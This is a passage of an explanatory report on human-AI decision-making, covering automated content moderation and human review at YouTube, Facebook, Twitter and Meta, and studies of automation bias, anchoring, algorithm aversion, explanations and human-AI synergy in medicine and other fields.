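Presenting two sides has had mixed results. In the DeepMind study, people who saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" did no better than those without help, possibly because they had twice as much to read. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a shorter version, showing people a model's top two answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong.

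The benefit of quotations may not last. When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. But that round was open to people who had taken part before, and practice had a large effect. By a later round, the average accuracy of individuals working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Quotations then gave no significant benefit, and showing the AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate. Dividing the work between the AI and these practised people, who had no assistance, gave 90.3% accuracy, so at most a small part of the 91.3% seems to depend on the quotations.

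Sending only uncertain cases to people also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected, a risk noted in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). The DeepMind figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no person would review. Those 125 made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors in the arrangement that scored 91.3%.

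## Content moderation on large platforms: automated removal, human review and appeals

Large platforms rely mostly on users to find the mistakes their software makes with high confidence. Users can report a post that stayed up or appeal when their own post is removed. Most figures on how well this works come from the platforms themselves.

### One post through the system

Suppose a woman writes a post quoting a slur that a man shouted at her on a bus. A classifier scores the post 83 out of 100 for hate speech. The platform automatically removes only posts that score 95 or above, so this one joins a queue for human moderators, ranked by score and by how fast each post is spreading. A post that scores too low for the queue stays up unless somebody reports it. On YouTube, for example, any logged-in user can flag a video, and human reviewers check the flags day and night.

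When a moderator removes a post because it contains a slur, the user who posted it can appeal. At Meta, appeals usually go to a human moderator, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. If the appeal succeeds, the post is restored, but many of the people who would have read it may have moved on by then.

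Winning an appeal may not stop the same mistake from happening again. Meta keeps banks of banned images, and its software removes posts that match them. A republished Verge report describes an Oversight Board case about a cartoon that was added to one of these banks by mistake. Of the 215 people who appealed removals, 98% won, yet Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the Board took up the case.

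### Moving the thresholds

In an invented example, users publish a million posts a day, and 3,000 of them break the rules. The classifier sorts them like this:

| Score | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 95 or above | 800 | 720 |
| 90–94 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 70–89 | 5,000 | 750 |
| 50–69 | 15,000 | 450 |
| Below 50 | 978,200 | 480 |

Moderators review 100 posts an hour and, to keep things simple, never make a mistake. The platform can then choose between rules such as these:

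| Software removes | People review | Wrongful removals | Violations left up | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 or above | 70–94 | 80 | 930 | 60 |
| 90 or above | 70–89 | 480 | 930 | 50 |
| 95 or above | 50–94 | 80 | 480 | 210 |
| 95 or above | Nothing | 80 | 2,280 | 0 |
| 70 or above | Nothing | 4,730 | 930 | 0 |

Lowering the removal threshold from 95 to 90 saves ten hours of review a day but causes 400 more wrongful removals. If the queue is extended down to 50, moderators find 450 more violations but need another 150 hours. That is three violations for each extra hour, compared with more than 22 an hour in the original queue.

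Real moderators make mistakes, and over-reliance on the AI would be a serious one here. If they approved the removal of every post in the first row's queue, the platform would wrongly remove 4,730 posts, as in the bottom row, and still pay for 60 hours of review.

### When the reviewers went home

In spring 2020, the pandemic emptied YouTube's and Facebook's review offices. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) sets out the company's two options. It could remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, or let software remove more content and accept more wrongful removals. YouTube chose the second option, and accepted the most errors in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

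The table combines YouTube's figures with those in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
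| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos YouTube removed in one quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

The doubled success rate is good evidence that accuracy fell, but it doesn't show how many removals were wrong. The error rate was 1.4% if every removal that nobody appealed was correct, and 50% if those removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. It was probably closer to 1.4%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But YouTube had stopped issuing most strikes (penalties against an account) for videos that no person had reviewed, so uploaders had less reason to appeal a wrong removal. YouTube also revised how it counted appeals that June, which makes comparisons between quarters a little less certain.

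The benefit is just as hard to measure. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) reports that, according to YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, 44% of the removed videos had no views. He offered this as proof of the power of AI, but a harmless video that the software removed immediately would also have had no views. The number of removals also does not measure how many harmful videos stayed up.

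Facebook's results differed by type of content. Guy Rosen, then its vice president for integrity, explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook acted on 911,000 such posts in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first. The figure had been 5 million at the end of 2019, so most of the fall came in the first quarter, when reviewers were at their desks until March. Their absence therefore can't explain all of it.

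The number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, and the share it found before any user reported them rose from 89% to 95%. By these figures, user reports led to about 1.1 million actions in each quarter, so nearly all of the increase came from software. Rosen credits better detection in English and the expansion of automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Some of those improvements came before the reviewers left, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of replacing people with software.

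Nobody outside the company could tell how many of the 22.5 million actions were mistakes. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that quarter, and it didn't estimate how much violence and nudity users were still seeing. Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) attributes both gaps to the shortage of reviewers, who normally checked the software's decisions and measured how well it worked. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised Facebook's approach and argued that human supervision and a way to contest removals are indispensable.

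The Taiwan FactCheck Center, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that by September 2020 YouTube was planning to give human reviewers a larger role again. It also reported that Claire Wardle of First Draft, a nonprofit that worked on misinformation, said AI had become much better at detecting violent or pornographic images but would struggle with a rambling three-hour conspiracy video. The return of human reviewers was only partial, as YouTube said it would send them to the areas where they had the most impact and kept working on its automated systems.

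### How much hate speech Twitter left up

Researchers can learn what a platform misses only by looking at posts that nobody removed or reported. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this with a sample of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. Three native speakers judged each tweet under Twitter's policy. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful.

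Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. That figure includes tweets that users deleted themselves, which the data don't separate from tweets Twitter removed. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted only 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Hateful tweets were at most 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than similar tweets that weren't hateful, while for scams the difference was 29 points. Most of the 20.4% therefore probably had little to do with hate speech enforcement. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

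Twitter may not have been unusual. Tonneau and colleagues cite leaked documents suggesting that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. This is compatible with the 95% that Facebook reported a year earlier, because that figure covers only posts that Facebook acted on.

The software the researchers tested was too inaccurate to remove hate speech on its own. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were merely offensive, and others quoted hate speech without endorsing it. GPT-5.1, a much newer language model, found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. But the older classifiers ranked tweets fairly well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%, so their scores are useful for deciding which tweets people should read first.

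### Could small teams remove 80%?

It is less clear how many people this would take. Hertie School's *Human-AI collaboration could improve the protection of social media users* (2025) reports a talk in which Manuel Tonneau said that AI flagging and a fairly small team of moderators could push moderation rates above 80%. But an earlier paper from the same project, *HateDay* (2024), reports that moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages.

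The 2026 paper gives estimates for two targets. One is to prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets (likes, replies and shares), which is used as a proxy for exposure. The other is to review 80% of the hateful tweets.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators to prevent 80% of exposure | Moderators to review 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 4,442 |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 8,885 |
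| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 26,654 |

These teams are fairly large, although they cover eight languages worldwide. Tonneau and colleagues treat the bottom row as both their main estimate and an upper limit, because platforms often use a single reviewer. On that estimate, the wages needed to prevent 80% of exposure would equal 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or 1.3% for English alone. With the staff the company later reported, moderators would have prevented about 24.5% of exposure. That figure is rough because it uses staff numbers from late 2023, after large job cuts, and assumes that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech.

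Reducing exposure takes less work because engagement is uneven. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no response in their first ten minutes, and 11% drew 80% of the engagement.

The simulation also uses engagement from those ten minutes twice, first to help decide which tweets moderators should see and then to count how much engagement they prevented. In reality, that engagement would already have happened. The result is meaningful only if tweets that spread early also spread later. This is plausible, but the relationship is imperfect, so the real benefit could be smaller.

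A larger problem is that the simulated moderators remove every hateful tweet they review, and the simulation doesn't count wrongful removals. Under the main estimate, they would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, of which at most 225,000 would be hateful. If they wrongly removed only 1% of the other tweets, about 55,000 permitted tweets would be lost each day. Using three reviewers per tweet should reduce such errors, but the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.50).

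### The move to language models

Companies have since cut human review instead of expanding it. Tonneau and colleagues cite a Reuters report from October 2024 that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs in a shift towards AI moderation. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would rely less on outside contractors as more advanced AI systems took over part of their work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are built on large language models.

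Meta says that in early tests language models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People will still decide matters such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to The Decoder, the company wants language models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year, and says they make 13% fewer errors than people on average.

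These results could well be real, since current models are far better at understanding context than the classifiers of 2020. But Meta didn't explain in its announcement how it decided which answers were mistakes or how difficult the posts were. Performance could also have declined on the posts where context matters most, even if the average improved. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless content and that there is too little oversight for such a fast change, but this is only one person's account and doesn't include an error rate either.

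### What a published error rate leaves out

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million. The figure also divides the mistakes by everything people posted, most of which nobody would consider removing. Under the second rule in the invented example, the platform wrongly removes 480 posts out of a million. That is 0.048%, well below Meta's 0.1%, although 19% of the platform's 2,550 removals are wrong.

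Estimates of how much violating content remains depend on the people who label the samples. Meta's figure for the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the same report, which Meta attributes to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same posts as the AI that removes violations, those posts will not appear in either the removal count or the prevalence estimate.

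The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish more, including indicators of how often their automated tools make mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues took their staffing figures by language from X's report under the Act, and those figures had not been public before. Compliance has been uneven, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations, the first fine under the Act. Error rates in these reports need the same scrutiny as Meta's, because a rate based on successful appeals would miss every mistake that nobody contested.

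Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reports on the Oversight Board's September 2026 decisions, including a case in which Meta automatically closed both a user's report and the appeal. TheРoard's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* covers another case, in which the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. The Board chooses its cases, so they can't show how often such failures happen, but the first case shows that a right to appeal doesn't guarantee that a person will look at the post. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes research it announced in October on how platforms should use language models in moderation.

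### Quotas, seconds and quality scores

Where people still review posts, their working conditions can push them towards the software's answer. In a 2020 report cited by Tonneau and colleagues, Paul Barrett put a moderator's workload at 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each over an eight-hour shift. This workload is reported, not measured, and will vary between companies. The 18 seconds per post at Snapchat was measured, but in an experiment with short texts.

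Suppose a moderator has to review 100 posts an hour, an average of 36 seconds each. If she spends three minutes reading the conversation around a doubtful post, she falls 144 seconds behind. If she can accept the software's label in 12 seconds, she saves 24 seconds per post, so she has to accept the label unchecked on six other posts to catch up. She may know that the labels are sometimes wrong and still not have time to check them.

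Quality scores can have a similar effect if a company grades moderators by how often an auditor agrees with them. If, say, auditors sided with the software 70% of the time on a certain kind of post, a moderator who thought the label was wrong would still score better on average by following it. The pressure is stronger if the auditor sees the same label, because the label may have influenced the auditor too.

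Most public information about quotas and quality scores comes from moderators and journalists. Their accounts can establish that the pressure exists, but not how many decisions it changes. The experiments with crowdworkers measured how far labels sway people but didn't vary quotas or scoring. The nearest measurement comes from medicine, where clinicians at Penda Health left fewer red alerts unresolved once managers began ranking them by how many they left, though coaching and better software may explain part of that change.

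## Why people follow wrong AI advice and reject correct advice

Time pressure and quality scores can push a moderator to accept the software's label, but people also accept wrong advice when nobody is hurrying or grading them. At other times they reject correct advice. Experimental results can seem to conflict on which mistake is the bigger problem. In one experiment, many radiologists repeated wrong mammogram ratings that the researchers had planted. In another, radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions only about a quarter of the weight they should have.

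### How one person can make both mistakes

Suppose a moderator judges 100 posts with advice from an AI that is right about 85 of them. She rejects 12 of the 85 correct recommendations and accepts 9 of the 15 wrong ones, so she gets 79 posts right, six fewer than if she had copied the AI. A researcher who looks only at the wrong recommendations will correctly report that she accepted 60% of them, which sounds like serious over-reliance. Another who counts all her mistakes will find, also correctly, that she made 12 by rejecting good advice and 9 by accepting bad advice.

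An experiment that tests only wrong advice or only correct advice can reveal only one of these mistakes. A case with a planted error can reveal only over-reliance, because it offers no correct advice to reject. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the researchers tested only correct advice to keep the study short, so they could not see whether their explanations also made people more willing to accept bad advice.

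The choice of participants also affects whether studies find automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the advice properly. That may well explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the radiologists misled by wrong advice on mammograms were experts doing a familiar task.

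### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research from the 1990s, describes an experiment that measured both.

Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

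| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. At those rates, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about 20% of events.

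The students followed wrong instructions even though they underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. A doctor who says in a survey that she distrusts AI may therefore still follow it when she is busy. The students with the aid also tracked the target no better than those without it, so there is no sign that they made good use of the attention they saved.

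A person can make a commission error because she never looks at the other evidence, or because she looks at it and believes the aid anyway. Making people look at the evidence would help only in the first case. In an influential 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey emphasised the role of attention. Both experts and beginners check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention.

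### Anchoring on a number

People can also be influenced by a number they have no reason to trust. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little.

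An AI's probability estimate is a much more believable anchor than a random number. Suppose a radiologist would put the chance of pneumonia at 60% from an X-ray alone. If she sees an AI prediction of 10% first, she might settle on 45%. She hasn't fully adopted the AI's estimate, but if she only treats patients whose chance of pneumonia is above 50%, this patient will go untreated. When the AI's prediction contains useful information, she should move somewhat towards it, so researchers can only call the shift a mistake if they know how far she should have moved.

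*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, treats anchoring and automation bias as separate effects. The distinction is useful in practice because a warning that the AI makes mistakes addresses people's trust in it, but anchoring can occur even when people don't trust the AI.

### Less effort when the AI is good

A more accurate AI gives people less reason to check its answers. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a simple model of this problem. A person can either accept the AI's answer or spend effort checking it. Checking always gives her the right answer, so it is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of being wrong is high enough to justify the effort.

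Suppose a person considers checking the AI's answer as bad as a 10% chance of a mistake. If the AI's confidence is 85% in every case, she always checks and is always right. If a better AI's confidence is 95%, she stops checking, and 5% of her decisions are wrong. The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions, although it saves her some work.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He checked their decisions against the applicants' real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had an AI that was right in 75%, 85% or 100% of cases. Recruiters with an AI read in the instructions how accurate it was, and practised with it on eight applications first.

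Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and followed its advice more often. They also scored significantly lower on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence. The difference in accuracy alone was small enough to be due to chance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the results differently. By his calculation, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. Recruiters with the more accurate AI would have gained more than 10 points by always following it, so they must have rejected correct advice on at least 10.6% of the applications, and on more if they caught any of its mistakes.

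The model doesn't account for this because, in it, people who make the effort are always right. In the experiment, a recruiter who copied the 85%-accurate AI without paying attention would easily have outperformed one who worked hard without it. Over-reliance through lack of effort is therefore a problem mainly when the person could have found the right answer. This is often true in medicine. For example, mammography readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the software missed.

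Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as making "a few" mistakes and the other as making "some", so the wording could have affected the recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a platform lets moderators accept a label with one click but requires a written reason to reject it, moderators will probably accept more wrong labels.

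### Looking for something that is almost never there

Better software also makes errors less often, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and that the software marks 90% of the cancers. A radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour will see a cancer about every three hours, but one that the software missed only about every 33 hours. If she looks carefully at every unmarked image, she will almost always find nothing, so it would be natural for her to start looking less carefully, even if she doesn't believe the software is perfect.

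### Distrust after a visible mistake

People sometimes reject an algorithm's good advice because they have seen the algorithm make mistakes, a tendency Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seem to have tolerated the human's mistakes more readily than the model's.

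The mistakes people see could therefore affect which advice they reject. A radiologist sees the software's false marks all day, since most marks in screening are on healthy women. When she and the software both miss a cancer, she may not find out until a year or two later, if at all. So she learns to distrust the marks but has little reason to doubt the software when it marks nothing. That could contribute to both ignored alerts and missed cancers.

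People may also reject good advice because they overestimate their own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Lee and Moray's finding that people are more likely to follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, overconfidence did far more damage than distrust of the AI. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the AI that was 75% accurate, but worse with the AI that was always right, because they were more willing to overrule the AI.

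People can misuse AI advice even when they trust it the right amount. The chest X-ray readers also counted the same evidence twice, which can lead to a wrong decision even when the advice is sound.

### Fear of being blamed

A doctor may follow advice she doubts because she expects to be blamed if she overrules it and turns out to be wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors and judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. They were harsher on the radiologists when the AI had correctly found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says that missing an abnormality the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

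Jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable when the AI's finding matched hers, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). A radiologist who is worried about being sued is therefore safer agreeing with the AI, whether or not it reports a problem. She also has a reason to accept its false alarms in particular, because a patient who has an unnecessary follow-up scan is much less likely to sue than one whose brain bleed she missed.

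The team's next experiment tested whether the way a radiologist used the AI would change jurors' views. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 people acted as jurors in a case where a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake.

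Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong also reduced the blame. A hospital that keeps reliable records of its AI's errors could therefore protect doctors who disagree with the AI.

These experiments measured jurors' opinions of invented cases. They show that radiologists have some reason to fear overruling an AI, but not how often that fear changes a diagnosis.

### Why explanations often fail

Showing people the AI's reasons can make them more accurate without helping them tell good advice from bad. If the AI is more accurate than they are, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out this problem in earlier research. In all the earlier studies it compared, people did better with AI and explanations than without them, but the AI alone did better still. In one,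 on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, people scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with AI, while the AI scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For some participants, the AI highlighted important words in the reviews or gave written reasons for its answers to the logic questions. Others saw only its answer and how confident it was.

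There was synergy on all three tasks, but explanations did not raise accuracy significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Explaining a second possible answer whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly raise accuracy either.

The participants were crowdworkers, and the AI systems were much weaker than today's. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw a chest X-ray, the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and, in most cases, an AI prediction.

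For half of the cases with AI, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting what had influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images clearly showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
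|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by 2.3 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They might have helped a little, but they did not undo the harm. MDedge reports that the loss in accuracy came mainly from lower specificity.

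These figures imply that, without explanations, the AI would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of its predictions were biased. With explanations, the limit would be about 33%, though the difference could be due to chance. An average effect can also hide serious harm to one group. If a model is biased against patients over 80, a hospital's overall results could improve while its oldest patients get worse care.

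Explanations have done little for specialists using accurate AI either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. Adding the explanation gained about seven correct readings out of 875, which could easily be chance. The conditions came one after another, so some of the improvement with the prediction may have come from looking at the scans again.

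Step-by-step reasoning from a language model may help radiologists more than a list of possible diagnoses. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found this in an experiment with 101 radiologists, but each group had only 23 to 30, so the result needs repeating before hospitals rely on it.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. This would explain why quotations helped fact-checkers while highlighted X-rays did not help Jabbour's clinicians. A fact-checker can see that a quotation contradicts the claim, but a clinician who sees which patch of bone influenced the model's output still has to diagnose the patient herself.

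### Showing doubt or staying silent

Showing the AI's confidence is easy, and it worked as well as explanations in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. But the AI can report high confidence in a wrong answer. The traffic light that helped doctors resist planted errors in ChatGPT's advice has the same limitation. When fact-checkers saw Gemini's reasoning and verdicts, a confidence score did not protect them from its errors.

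The AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had (false negatives), possibly because they took the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, hospitals should make "the AI could not judge this case" look very different from "the AI found nothing".

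For a serious disease, withholding uncertain AI answers could be worse for patients even if total accuracy improves. Suppose it prevents ten false alarms but causes three missed cancers in every 1,000 patients. Doctors would make seven fewer mistakes, but many patients would prefer ten false alarms to three missed cancers.

### Asking people to decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The simplest example is requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* reports reduces over-reliance. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared several forcing steps with ordinary explanations. People relied less on wrong advice with the forcing steps, but they gave the lowest ratings to the steps that reduced over-reliance most. Doctors might therefore look for ways around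 the most effective steps.

Deciding first should especially help with omission errors, because a reader has to search the whole image before she knows what the software marked. It also reduces anchoring on the AI's number, but she may anchor on her own answer instead. When Moes and colleagues (1999) gave college students an automated aid's decisions only after they had made their own, 67% of the students chose to ignore the aid. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, ignoring it could easily do more harm than the over-reliance that deciding first prevents.

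The extra time can also be expensive. If an independent first answer added ten seconds per post, the Snapchat moderators would review about 129 posts an hour instead of 200, and the company would need 56% more moderators to do the same work. Asking for a first answer on a random tenth of the posts would require only about 6% more moderators. This wouldn't directly prevent mistakes on the other posts, but it would show how often moderators changed a correct answer after seeing the label.

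In radiology, reading the image before seeing the AI's result may add very little work, because a radiologist has to read the image anyway. In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw the AI's marks or alerts only after they had read the image themselves. The mock-juror results suggest that reading the image again after seeing the AI's result could also reduce a radiologist's legal risk, as long as the hospital records both readings.

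### What training and feedback can change

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes, then tested them alone and in two-person crews. The training reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction) but not omission errors (missing a problem the aid didn't report). This makes sense, because people can question a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an unreported problem. The crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second person offers little protection if both rely on the same aid.

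Doctors trained in how language models fail were still sometimes misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded much earlier that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. That may be too pessimistic about commission errors (following wrong advice), but there is little evidence on how long any improvement from training lasts.

Feedback on each decision should be more useful because it shows people when they were wrong to follow or overrule the AI, but they may need many more cases than two experiments provided to learn when their doubts about its advice are justified. The fact-checkers in the GPT-4o experiment learned the right answer after each of their 30 statements and were still overconfident. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also had feedback during practice, yet those with the 85%-accurate AI went on to reject a lot of correct advice.

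Ordinary work provides little feedback on rare errors, but an organisation could provide more by planting test cases. Airports already insert pictures of fictional weapons into some baggage scans and tell the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. A breast screening programme could likewise insert old mammograms on which the software had missed a cancer. Radiologists would then encounter unmarked cancers more often and learn when they had stopped looking for them. However, the extra mammograms would take time to read, and radiologists might recall more healthy women if they came to expect cancers more often than they occur.

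## Advice or division of labour: what the studies show together

Planted test cases and feedback are meant to help people use AI advice better. An organisation can also divide the cases between people and software instead of giving people advice on every case. That choice depends partly on how often people with AI advice have done better than both people alone and AI alone.

### A hundred experiments pooled

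The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues provides the broadest evidence, covering 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

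People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which of them was better.

| Better alone | Comparisons | People with AI against people alone | People with AI against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
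| The AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| The person | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

In the bottom row, the person is better than the AI, so both figures measure the same thing. They differ only because they come from separate statistical models.

The experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs shows the same pattern. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, and participants came from the same pool and used the same screen, but synergy occurred only on the birds, where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Participants with AI help reached 90% on the birds, so they must have correctly identified at least 63% of the birds that the AI got wrong. They reached only 69% on the reviews, so they must have rejected at least 5% of the AI's correct advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

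The average is a poor guide to any particular system, because about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments, not sampling error. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people working with AI did better than both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. The researchers also found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published, so the augmentation estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

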